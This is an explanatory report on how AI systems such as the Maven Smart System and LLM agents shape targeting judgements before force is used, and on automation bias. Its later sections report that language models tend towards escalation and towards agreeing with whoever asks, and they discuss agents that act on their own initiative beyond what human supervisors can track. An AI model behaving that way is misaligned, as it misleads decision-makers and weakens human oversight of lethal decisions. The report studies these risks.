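# AI Judgements Before the Decision to Use Force, and Who Answers for Them

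## What has to be judged before force is used?

Targeting means choosing what an armed force will attack, ranking the choices and matching a weapon or other means to each. Most of it happens before any commander approves an attack. Analysts identify buildings and people, planners compare targets, and specialists forecast what a bomb would do to the neighbourhood. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or shape many of these judgements, while armed forces maintain that a human still makes the final decision. An arrangement in which no attack goes ahead until a person approves it is called *human in the loop*.

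The value of that approval depends on the judgements made before it. A *precursor judgement* is a finding or assessment, such as "this building is a barracks", that a later decision to use force relies on. Armed forces organise these judgements in a *targeting cycle*, which runs from setting objectives to assessing the results of an attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both divide the cycle into six phases, though staffs often work on several at once and return to earlier ones. The American details below date from 2018. A newer edition may be in force, but a doctrine chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) indicates that only holders of a military access card can open current US joint publications online.

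### One compound, six phases

In a hypothetical case, an analyst suspects that an armed group houses its fighters in a walled compound on the edge of a town. The compound has two long buildings, a yard and a gate wide enough for lorries, and there is a clinic across the road.

In phase one of the cycle, before the compound comes up, the commander decides what the campaign should achieve, such as stopping the group from sending fighters to the front. Guidance then sets out which targets have priority, what counts as identification and who may approve what. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the broad sets of targets. These choices determine how much a barracks will matter, and therefore what analysts look for.

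In target development, the second phase, analysts try to work out what the compound is. NATO's basic record for a potential target has five entries: identification, location, function, significance and description. Imagery supplies the location and description fairly directly, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that analysts often struggle to discern function and have to infer it from known facts. Pictures of thirty men entering at dusk and leaving by lorry at dawn would fit either a garrison or a dormitory for building labourers. Analysts also have to judge who is inside, since even a real barracks may have cooks or families in it.

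NATO uses the term *positive identification* for reasonable certainty that an object with a known function and location is a valid military objective. If doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilians, NATO presumes that it is not contributing to military action. The United States has entered a formal reservation to that presumption, arguing that customary law does not contain it. Two allies could therefore start from different presumptions when assessing the same ambiguous footage.

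Analysts must also work out how much the compound matters. In the American method, a target's importance depends mainly on its relation to other targets in the same system, which here is the group's means of housing and moving its men. Analysts consider how long the enemy could operate before the loss affected it, how quickly it could recover, and how much spare capacity it has. If the group could move its fighters into farmhouses within two days, destroying the compound would achieve little.

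If a commander sees a high risk that staff have mischaracterised a target, intelligence agencies can then review it. The Joint Chiefs keep this *vetting* optional because reviewing every target would overload the agencies. *Validation* checks that the target fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when forces may fire. NATO's version also checks the accuracy and credibility of the sources. Once a board has validated the compound, a unit may put it forward for attack in a given period. This is *target nomination*, which means proposing a person, object or place for attack before anyone approves it. Staffs merge the nominations into one ranked list and draw a cut line through it when it is longer than the available forces can handle.

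In phase three, specialists predict what a given weapon would do to the compound and everything near it. They feed a model the size, shape and hardness of the buildings, together with the weapon's angle of fall and other delivery conditions, and the model predicts the damage. They also produce a *collateral damage estimate*, a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attack would cause. This estimate depends on the distance to the clinic, the type of weapon and the hour. The Joint Chiefs caution planners against applying an estimate made for one set of circumstances to another. For example, an estimate for a small bomb at three in the morning is no guide to the effects of a larger one at noon, when the clinic's waiting room is full. NATO describes the estimation method as an aid to the commander's judgement, and the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding a strike on casualty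 figures alone.

In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list. In phase five, the units that will carry out the attack plan it in detail, and someone has to check whether the information is still current. Fighters may have left since the file was compiled, and displaced families may have moved in. NATO doctrine is to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff have to make the same judgements within hours or minutes. The Joint Chiefs hold them to the same general standards, but accept that they may know less about the target before they strike.

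Phase six follows the attack and includes *battle damage assessment*, the judgement of what the attack hit and whether to strike again. The assessment has a physical part (did the roofs collapse?), a functional part (can anyone still live there?) and a part about the wider system (are fewer fighters reaching the front?). Staff use the answers to recommend either attacking again or taking the compound off the list. NATO treats a recommendation to attack again as one of the drivers of the next round of the cycle.

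What is seen after one strike can become the identification for the next. This happened during an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan, which the Joint Chiefs use as an illustration. On the night of 16 September 2003, an AC-130 gunship attacked a target outside a remote village and was assessed to have killed eight enemy fighters. The same evening, a drone found what the staff took to be about 25 Taliban fighters leaving down a narrow valley, and planners used that observation to prepare further attacks.

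### Four kinds of precursor judgement

The questions about the compound fall into four kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

*Classification* covers what a place is, who a person is, and whether either has changed. These questions, such as whether the thirty men are fighters, have true answers even when nobody on the attacking side knows them.

*Nomination and ranking* cannot be checked against such a fact. The compound's rank depends on what the commander wants to achieve, so with the same information, one competent commander could rank it fourteenth and another fortieth. A ranking can still be bad if it rests on a false classification or on a goal that nobody would defend openly.

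*Estimation* concerns the future. If an attack kills three civilians when the estimate was two, that does not prove the estimate wrong, because a forecast allows for some spread. Investigators can tell that estimates are too low on average only by comparing them with counts of the dead from many attacks.

That count belongs to *assessment after the attack*, which is usually done remotely, using camera images of the rubble. This assessment affects the decision on a second strike and also the other three kinds of judgement, which depend on it for correction. If assessors record every dead man in the compound as a fighter, the original classification will look accurate and the collateral damage estimate will look cautious, whether or not they were. A similar compound will then seem safer to strike than it is.

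### What the approving officer sees

The officer who approves the attack does not repeat this work. Target folders are long, and the Joint Chiefs have staff condense them into *target briefs*. The summary file holds data on the target, the expected effects of the available weapons, the collateral damage estimate and the odds that the weapon will reach its target. For the compound, the officer might have one page:

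| Entry | Content | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Barracks | Imagery analyst |
| Occupants | About 30 fighters | Intelligence staff |
| Last confirmed | Yesterday, 18:00 | Surveillance unit |
| Priority | 14th on the list | Targeting staff |
| Expected civilian deaths | 2 | Collateral damage analyst |

Others have filled in every field, and the officer only has to decide whether to attack a barracks that holds thirty fighters, when the attack would probably kill two civilians. The officer may weigh that question carefully and still make the wrong decision if an earlier judgement was mistaken. Approving the attack means accepting that the place is a barracks, that the thirty people there are fighters and that nothing has changed since yesterday evening.

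If each of the five entries had a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 77 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, and that can be worse, because one wrong word in the first row can make the rest of the page wrong without any visible sign. If the men are actually labourers, killing them brings no military advantage, and the expected civilian toll rises by thirty, to 32.

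All of this predates AI, and no commander of a large force could work without a staff. The officer can ask the analyst why the entry is "barracks" and not "dormitory". Planners have to brief the reasoning behind their selections, lawyers take part, and NATO calls for formal records of the decision-making, especially during target development and at the commander's decision. According to the Joint Chiefs, vetting by intelligence agencies clarifies the uncertainty about a target, but the agencies do not share in the risk of the strike by doing so.

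The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, observes at the start of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that one software system can merge several analyses, each of which used to involve a person, into a single output. The user then has only to approve or reject a finished plan. That decision depends on whether to trust the system, and there may be no analyst to consult.

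### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A *decision-support system* is software that analyses, ranks or recommends but does not itself apply force. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place autonomous weapons only in the mission execution stage of the targeting cycle, while support systems can be used throughout. However, they thought in 2025 that using support systems to set overall objectives was still more aspiration than practice.

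Autonomous weapons and support systems also leave different judgements to people. People who use an autonomous weapon decide in advance what kind of target it may attack, for instance vehicles with a certain radar signature, inside a certain area, for the next two hours. The weapon then applies that description to each vehicle it detects. With a support system, a person decides whether to attack a particular target, such as a compound. A false identification by an autonomous weapon therefore leads directly to an attack, whereas one by a support system does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

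Support tools are much older than the current wave of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that armed forces have used them for decades, for example to detect objects in the sky or to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. They advise caution about the word "support", since a tool can weaken the judgement it is supposed to help. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023 that the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can narrow or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions.

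In practice, the same system can fall into either category, depending on its settings and how people use it. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator orders each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. An operator's habits can also change the category, even when the machine stays the same. Blanchard and Bruun observe that an operator who passively approves whatever the system recommends is in effect using an autonomous weapon.

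Specialists also disagree on where to draw the line. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel at which the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska drew it at the connection to a weapon. Klonowska counts software as a decision-making system if it can turn its own output into force, whether or not a human is in the loop. By that test, a Patriot is on the weapon side in both modes. Nobody can get around the test by adding an approval button, but it is little help in classifying a stand-alone program whose recommendations nobody ever refuses.

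### The legal rules and the senses of responsibility

Three rules of the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, bear on the decision about the compound:

- *Distinction* permits attacks only on fighters and military objectives. If the compound is a dormitory for labourers, nobody may attack it.
- *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
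- *Precautions in attack* are the duties to take constant care, to verify the target and to minimise civilian harm as far as feasible.

No single entry in the file is enough to make any of these judgements. Neil Davison of the ICRC told the panel that, according to Woodcock, an algorithm only ever supplies a technical proxy for a legal judgement. Software may detect a rifle in someone's hands or the outline of a tank, but whether an attack is lawful at that moment also depends on what the person is doing and which civilians are nearby.

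The ICRC holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for such legal determinations and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine. But "responsibility" has several meanings. Suppose the attack goes ahead and the dead turn out to be labourers. The *liability of the state* is its duty to answer for its forces' breaches of international law and to make reparation, even if no court convicts anyone. *Criminal guilt* attaches to an individual, and a court must establish what that person did and with what state of mind. *Moral blame* does not depend on a court ruling, and may fall on an analyst who broke no law but typed "barracks" without double-checking. The *duty to explain oneself* requires the officer to say what they decided and on what grounds, even if everybody acted reasonably.

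A state can pay compensation for an attack even when nobody is guilty or to blame. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which it seems someone should answer, though nobody meets the conditions for blame. Blanchard and Bruun describe two obstacles to holding anyone to account: systems whose outputs people cannot explain, and the problem of "many hands", in which an outcome reflects the choices of many people at different times. At the compound, those people could include the engineer who trained the image classifier, the analyst who accepted its label, the specialist who forecast two deaths and the officer who signed.

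## Which of these judgements do AI systems now make, and how?

Software can now help fill in every row of the page the officer at the compound received. Most programs do one narrow job, such as finding lorries in a video or working out which aircraft could reach a target soonest. The US military's *Maven Smart System* brings many of these jobs together on one screen, and researchers and reporters have described it in unusual detail.

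### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, launched Project Maven to bring machine learning into military operations, starting with drone video. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book on the project, says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that five people could watch the feeds all day and still miss a lot. By 2019, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage. Units fighting the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria were using Maven's first software by the end of 2017. The US military also tried early Maven tools in Somalia, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that they reduced harm there.

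Google supplied some of the early technology but did not renew its contract in 2018, after employees protested. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted more than a video tool. He imagined a digital map on which an operator could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. Palantir, an American data company, turned the idea into the Maven Smart System. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of Cukor's struggle was to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI directly to the people running operations.

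*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews to describe how the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, refined Maven in exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire. In early 2022, members of the corps joined a targeting cell in Europe that looked for Russian forces in Ukraine and passed what it found to the Ukrainians. In May 2024, a five-year contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it had more than 20,000 users, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS puts the current number at roughly 80,000, but only by extrapolating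 from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. When a vehicle turns up in drone video, the descriptions by CSIS and Probasco suggest roughly this sequence:

1. A computer-vision model puts a yellow box and a label on the vehicle.
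2. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
3. A user selects the vehicle as a possible target.
4. An algorithm lists the aircraft or guns that could strike it, and the user picks one.
5. The request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. The chosen unit fires, and analysts examine the damage.

### Finding objects and combining the feeds

*Object detection* takes over the job of looking through every image. To build a detector, people first draw boxes around vehicles, ships or launchers in old images and label each one. Thousands of people did this kind of work for Maven. A training program then adjusts a model until its boxes and labels match the human ones. For each new image, the model produces labeled boxes with confidence scores, and the screen shows those that score above a set level.

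Satellites collect more imagery than any staff could review by eye. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. When detection software screens the images first, analysts mostly look at what it flags, so nobody may ever see what it misses.

A detector also recognises only appearances. At the compound it could find the two long buildings and a lorry at the gate, but somebody would still have to infer whether the buildings were a barracks. It also works better in some settings than in others. In early 2022 the algorithms had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and companies retrained them overnight on images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. Soldiers told Probasco they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed.

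*Data fusion* replaces the work of collecting and comparing reports from separate systems. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had replaced eight or nine systems (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

Fusion software converts the feeds to common coordinates and a common clock, works out which detections belong to the same object, and draws one symbol for each object on the map. Matching detections to objects is a judgement. Suppose a radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera tracks one nearby at 38. They could be the same lorry, measured from different angles with different delays, or two lorries. Davidovic (2026) uses this example in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* and explains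 that conventional software needs rules tuned to each pairing of sensors. The commander sees tidy symbols whether the software has wrongly merged two vehicles, which removes one from the map, or wrongly split one, which makes a convoy look bigger than it is.

A fused map also carries over out-of-date entries from its sources. According to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, out-of-date intelligence maps led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, though Klare notes that it is unclear whether AI was involved.

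### Scoring people

Analysts used to assess suspected fighters one at a time, using informants, intercepts and surveillance, whereas a scoring system assesses a whole population. It starts with people whom analysts have already identified as fighters and looks for features that distinguish them from everyone else. It then scores every other person by how closely they resemble that group.

Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a system called Skynet, which the US National Security Agency reportedly used to look for couriers working for terrorist organisations. It used records from Pakistan's mobile phone network, including people's travel and contacts. A high score marked a suspected courier. The scores could inform drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of identifying a target. Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, reportedly draws on phone and messaging patterns,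 social media connections and frequent changes of address, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026).

These features are only clues. A courier may travel often and change phones, but so may a salesman, and people in a war zone change address because their homes have been bombed. The score also depends on whom the analysts counted as fighters in their examples. If those include policemen or barracks cooks, other policemen and cooks will score highly.

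Someone then has to decide how high a score must be before the system flags a person. In this invented example, a territory has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 20,000 are fighters.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other people flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Other people flagged | 9,800 | 980 |
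| Everyone flagged | 27,800 | 12,980 |
| Fighters as a share of those flagged | about 65% | about 92% |
| Fighters missed | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Even a 1 per cent error rate produces 9,800 errors when applied to 980,000 people. At the looser threshold, more than a third of the names on the list belong to people who are not fighters. The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of these mistakes but misses four times as many fighters.

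The looser threshold adds 14,820 people to the list, of whom 6,000, about 40 per cent, are fighters. A commander who asks for a longer list therefore adds mostly people who are not fighters, even though most people on the full list still are. These proportions also depend on how many fighters there are, which the attacker may not know. If there were only 10,000, fewer than half the people on the longer list would be fighters.

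Before anyone reviews a case, whoever sets the threshold has judged how much error is acceptable. That person may be an engineer, an intelligence officer or a commander who wants more targets. An analyst who later checks the names can remove some of the mistakes, but only with enough time and with evidence beyond the score.

### Ranking, weapons, civilians and damage

Staffs used to merge their target nominations by hand into a single ranked list. Klare reports that since late 2024, when Maven gained a language model, commanders have been able to generate lists by type of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank the targets by strategic importance. Klare does not explain how the software measures importance, but any ranking reflects somebody's priorities. A generated list can hide disagreements about those priorities that a staff might otherwise have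 argued about openly.

Wood and colleagues distinguish between systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets. Both can make the same mistake, such as taking a labourer for a fighter. But a system that nominates targets already proposes whom to kill, and Wood and colleagues worry that people will use it to offload a weighty moral decision.

*Matching weapons to targets* is more mechanical. Maven's algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software need not be AI. Kropyva, which a Ukrainian volunteer group developed in 2014, sends a target's coordinates from a tablet to the nearest artillery battery, and some experts regard such tools as traditional software. Staff can easily check whether an aircraft has enough fuel, but they may find it harder to notice what the ranking leaves out.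 If it favours speed, it will rank a fast jet with a large bomb above a slower aircraft whose smaller bomb would spare the clinic across the road from the compound.

Much less is public about how Maven helps to *estimate civilian presence*. CSIS says the same display includes information on civilian populations, and blue boxes on the map mark places that forces may not strike. Palantir's list of six basic functions, which is not exhaustive, has no separate entry for civilian harm. In principle, software could take over some of the specialist's work by inferring occupancy from indirect signs. Suppose forty people lived in a block of flats before the war, and half the phones in the district have since gone silent. A simple model would estimate that twenty people are in the block. The district average would not show whether this block is empty or has taken in sixty displaced relatives, and phones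 also go silent when the power is out.

For *damage assessment*, Probasco described Maven in 2024 as a place where analysts could store their findings. Klare reports that the system also reviews damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes. This replaces the staff who would otherwise read the reports and recommend what to attack next, and a mistaken report could shape the new list before anyone questions it.

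### What language models added

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The first LLM in Maven was Claude, made by Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. In mid-2026 it was still unclear which models would replace it in Maven.

The best-known figure for what LLMs contribute comes from Manson. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before LLMs and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), a summary of a television programme featuring Manson. CSIS cites a similar claim from Manson's book. In the book, an unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed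 and LLMs with a further fivefold increase. Both figures reached the public through the same reporter, so they may rest on the same source.

It is also unclear what counts as processing a target. The term could cover anything from sorting a detection to completing a file for approval, but it cannot mean striking a target. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. Manson cautioned in the interview with Hendrix that the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI. Over the first 38 days, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck, or about 340 a day. If the figure of 5,000 is right, the software could process targets far faster than American forces were attacking them.

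Other productivity figures also measure output per person or per hour, not how many decisions were right. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Probasco. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen.

The language models speed up the steps around the detections but do not find targets by looking at video, Manson told Bateman. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told Manson that an LLM can absorb thousands of detections, find patterns across time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible responses. The software then contributes judgements such as "they are preparing to move", which are much harder to check against an image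 than "that is a lorry". When an analyst asks for a summary, the model also selects which of the thousands of detections to mention.

### Assessments before a war begins

Governments also rely on precursor judgements when they decide whether to fight at all, including judgements about whether an attack is coming, what a war could achieve and whether a limited strike would set off a larger conflict. Nadibaidze and colleagues list early warning and simulation among the possible uses of AI at this level, but in 2024 they found few details of actual systems.

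Intelligence staff give warning by comparing current activity with what they regard as normal. Software could do the same with many more ship movements and intercepted signals. Manson suggests that this might help the United States to tell a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan from an invasion disguised as one. As with scoring people, the rarity of real cases is a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 exercises for every invasion, and that a system detects 90 per cent of invasions but mistakes 5 per cent of exercises for one. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Such an alarm would justify sending more reconnaissance aircraft, but it would be a very bad reason to attack first. Developers would also have few real invasions on which to train the system.

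Forecasts of success and escalation raise deeper difficulties. Renic (2026) examines them in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* through just war theory, which concerns when war is morally permissible. One of its principles rules out wars with no reasonable prospect of success. A more recent one, for limited strikes, requires leaders to consider the probability of escalation. Both seem to require forecasts, and Renic concedes that people forecast badly. Leaders have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory, and Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly in 2022. AI could gather more data and has no desire for revenge.

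Renic nevertheless expects AI to make decisions about using force worse. Success for Ukraine might mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state, and a model cannot calculate the odds of success until someone chooses which of these counts. In Libya in 2011, the military outcome of NATO's intervention was never in doubt. A model that predicted victory would have been correct, but leaders could still have failed to ask what would happen to the country afterwards. Renic adds that luck and the will to fight are hard to measure, and that a precise-looking percentage may lead people to forget them.

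This is a strong argument against asking a model for the odds of "success", but a weaker one against narrower questions, such as how long a stock of missiles would last, where staff can compare past forecasts with what happened. Renic also considers the reply that AI is more likely to inform limited strikes than full-scale wars. For limited strikes, the forecast of escalation matters most, and Manson points to studies in which language models tended towards escalation, and to their tendency to agree with the person asking. Manson said in March 2026 that the US military was beginning to experiment with asking AI such strategic questions, but did not expect the military to rely on the answers.

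### What forces use and what they plan

Company demonstrations make it easy to confuse existing tools with future ones. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst questions an AI assistant about the battlefield, receives several courses of action and chooses one. According to CSIS, the video showed capabilities that were planned at the time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) classified American contracts by whether the evidence for LLM use was explicit or inferred, and listed Maven's as inferred. CSIS has since reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe several LLM tools within Maven, including one that provides interactive assistants.

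Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to process large volumes of operational data, draft plans and orders, and test courses of action in automated war games. It was a prototype when Drinkall wrote.

| Judgement | Status in public reporting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling objects in imagery | In use since 2017 | Nadibaidze and colleagues |
| Fusing many feeds | In use across US commands | CSIS |
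| Scoring people | Reported American and Israeli use | Nadibaidze and colleagues; Wood and colleagues |
| Ranking targets | Reported as available to US commanders | Klare |
| Matching weapons to targets | Reported use in the Iran war | Klare |
| Estimating civilian presence | Population data on the map; method unclear | CSIS |
| Turning damage reports into new target lists | Reported as available to US commanders | Klare |
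| Drafting campaign plans | Prototype in 2025 | Drinkall |
| Advising on strategy and escalation | Early American trials | Bateman and Manson |
| Fusion run by LLM agents | Planned; present extent unclear | Davidovic |

### LLM agents and the argument that they displace judgement

An *LLM agent* is a large language model with tools and memory that let it plan and carry out steps towards a goal. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to the execution of attacks. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that some of these uses are incompatible with human judgement. Her main example is an imagined version of Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software. She stresses that there is no public evidence that the real Lattice runs on an LLM agent.

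Four features make agents attractive for fusing data, in her account:

- *Initiative.* An agent can redirect a drone, consult another sensor or carry on without asking anyone. If it has a record of tree shade altering a vehicle's apparent colour, it may accept a lower confidence score the next time.
- *Interpretation.* An agent can read sensor data, intercepts and patrol reports together. When a drone shows four vehicles and an intercept mentions fuel for a different number, it may treat the mismatch as a clue instead of discarding one report.
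- *Goal-directedness.* Told to maintain air superiority over a sector, an agent breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them when a new aircraft appears on radar.
- *Dynamic memory.* An agent may have rated an area as low-threat six hours ago, then raise the rating because new radar data resemble a pattern that came before an earlier ambush.

With conventional software, people decide in advance when the program must ask for help and how confident it must be, as they did when they set the threshold in the person-scoring example. An agent with initiative and memory could change the threshold from case to case, so no person would have chosen the level of error that applied to a particular vehicle or building. The same commander's order could also lead to different results in two situations that look identical to an observer, who would struggle to tell whether the agent had made a mistake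 or had used something it stored earlier.

Davidovic's modest test is that human judgement should be among the first things people would mention when explaining why an attack happened. Forces usually strike one target and not another mainly because of the commander's aims and the data about the possible targets. If an AI agent has reinterpreted the aims and has selected and interpreted the data, the person nominally in charge of that stage no longer explains much about the outcome, and Davidovic concludes that human judgement there has become ineffectual. She limits this conclusion to uses such as data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, and accepts that other military agents may remain compatible with human control.

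Davidovic considers three objections, one of which is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She agrees that humans need not decide every step, but replies that an agent's changing goals and memory put too much distance between the designers' intentions and a particular strike. That distance surely depends on the agent. Her reply is convincing for an agent that receives a broad order and many tools, but less so for one that is only allowed to choose which camera to point at a road.

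Others propose that people supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic answers that no human could follow so many rapid steps, so another AI system would have to monitor it. The human supervisors would then judge whether the agents were performing as expected, not whether the building was a barracks. She leaves open whether that would be enough. People could still inspect a sample of the discarded data afterwards. This would not save the victims of a particular mistake, but it might reveal that an agent regularly ignored a certain kind of evidence.

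The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision to attack. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out his alibi. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, people would first explain the wrongful charge by what the police officer withheld. The comparison shows how much power lies in selecting evidence, but someone could question the police officer about the omission, and a prosecutor who asks for the whole police file can find the alibi. A military officer could check the data an AI agent left out only if the system keeps it and the officer has the time and inclination to look.

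## Does the person who approves an attack still judge it?

An officer's approval is a judgement only if the officer would have refused a bad target. If the officer would have signed whatever the software proposed, the signature has no effect on who is attacked. This can happen when the officer trusts the machine too much, has too little time, cannot see the evidence, or receives a list that leaves out information the officer needs.

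*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong output, such as the label "barracks" on a dormitory. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because no alert appeared, for instance when the software has not registered that families have moved into a compound. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

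### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is the most direct test on future officers. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were about the same age and had also attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, going by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their minds. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI or a human analyst, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

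In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the correct answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Both figures include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

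They also reported that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the published total is 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

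It is also unclear why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but do not claim to have proved this. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent. The public had also taken the survey three years earlier, in 2022, before chatbots became common. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. The gap may be due to something else about the cadets, such as their training, or to the time between the surveys.

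The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser in the experiment was wrong just as often as the other one. The cadets were trusting what the researchers told them about the adviser, which is sensible only if it is true.

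### Following wrong answers

Other experiments have found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 135 people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds apiece, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

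The participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. They still reversed their answers in 58.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. In an online version with 423 people, Holbrook and colleagues found that participants reversed their answers in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box was almost as persuasive as an animated humanoid.

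One likely reason for the contrast with West Point is how much evidence participants could still consult. In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could compare the picture with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a brief image, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answers than those who did not. An officer who receives a one-page summary of a compound also has little basis for contradicting it.

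But people also defer when they have everything they need to work out the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
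| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who consulted it adopted its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to it raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

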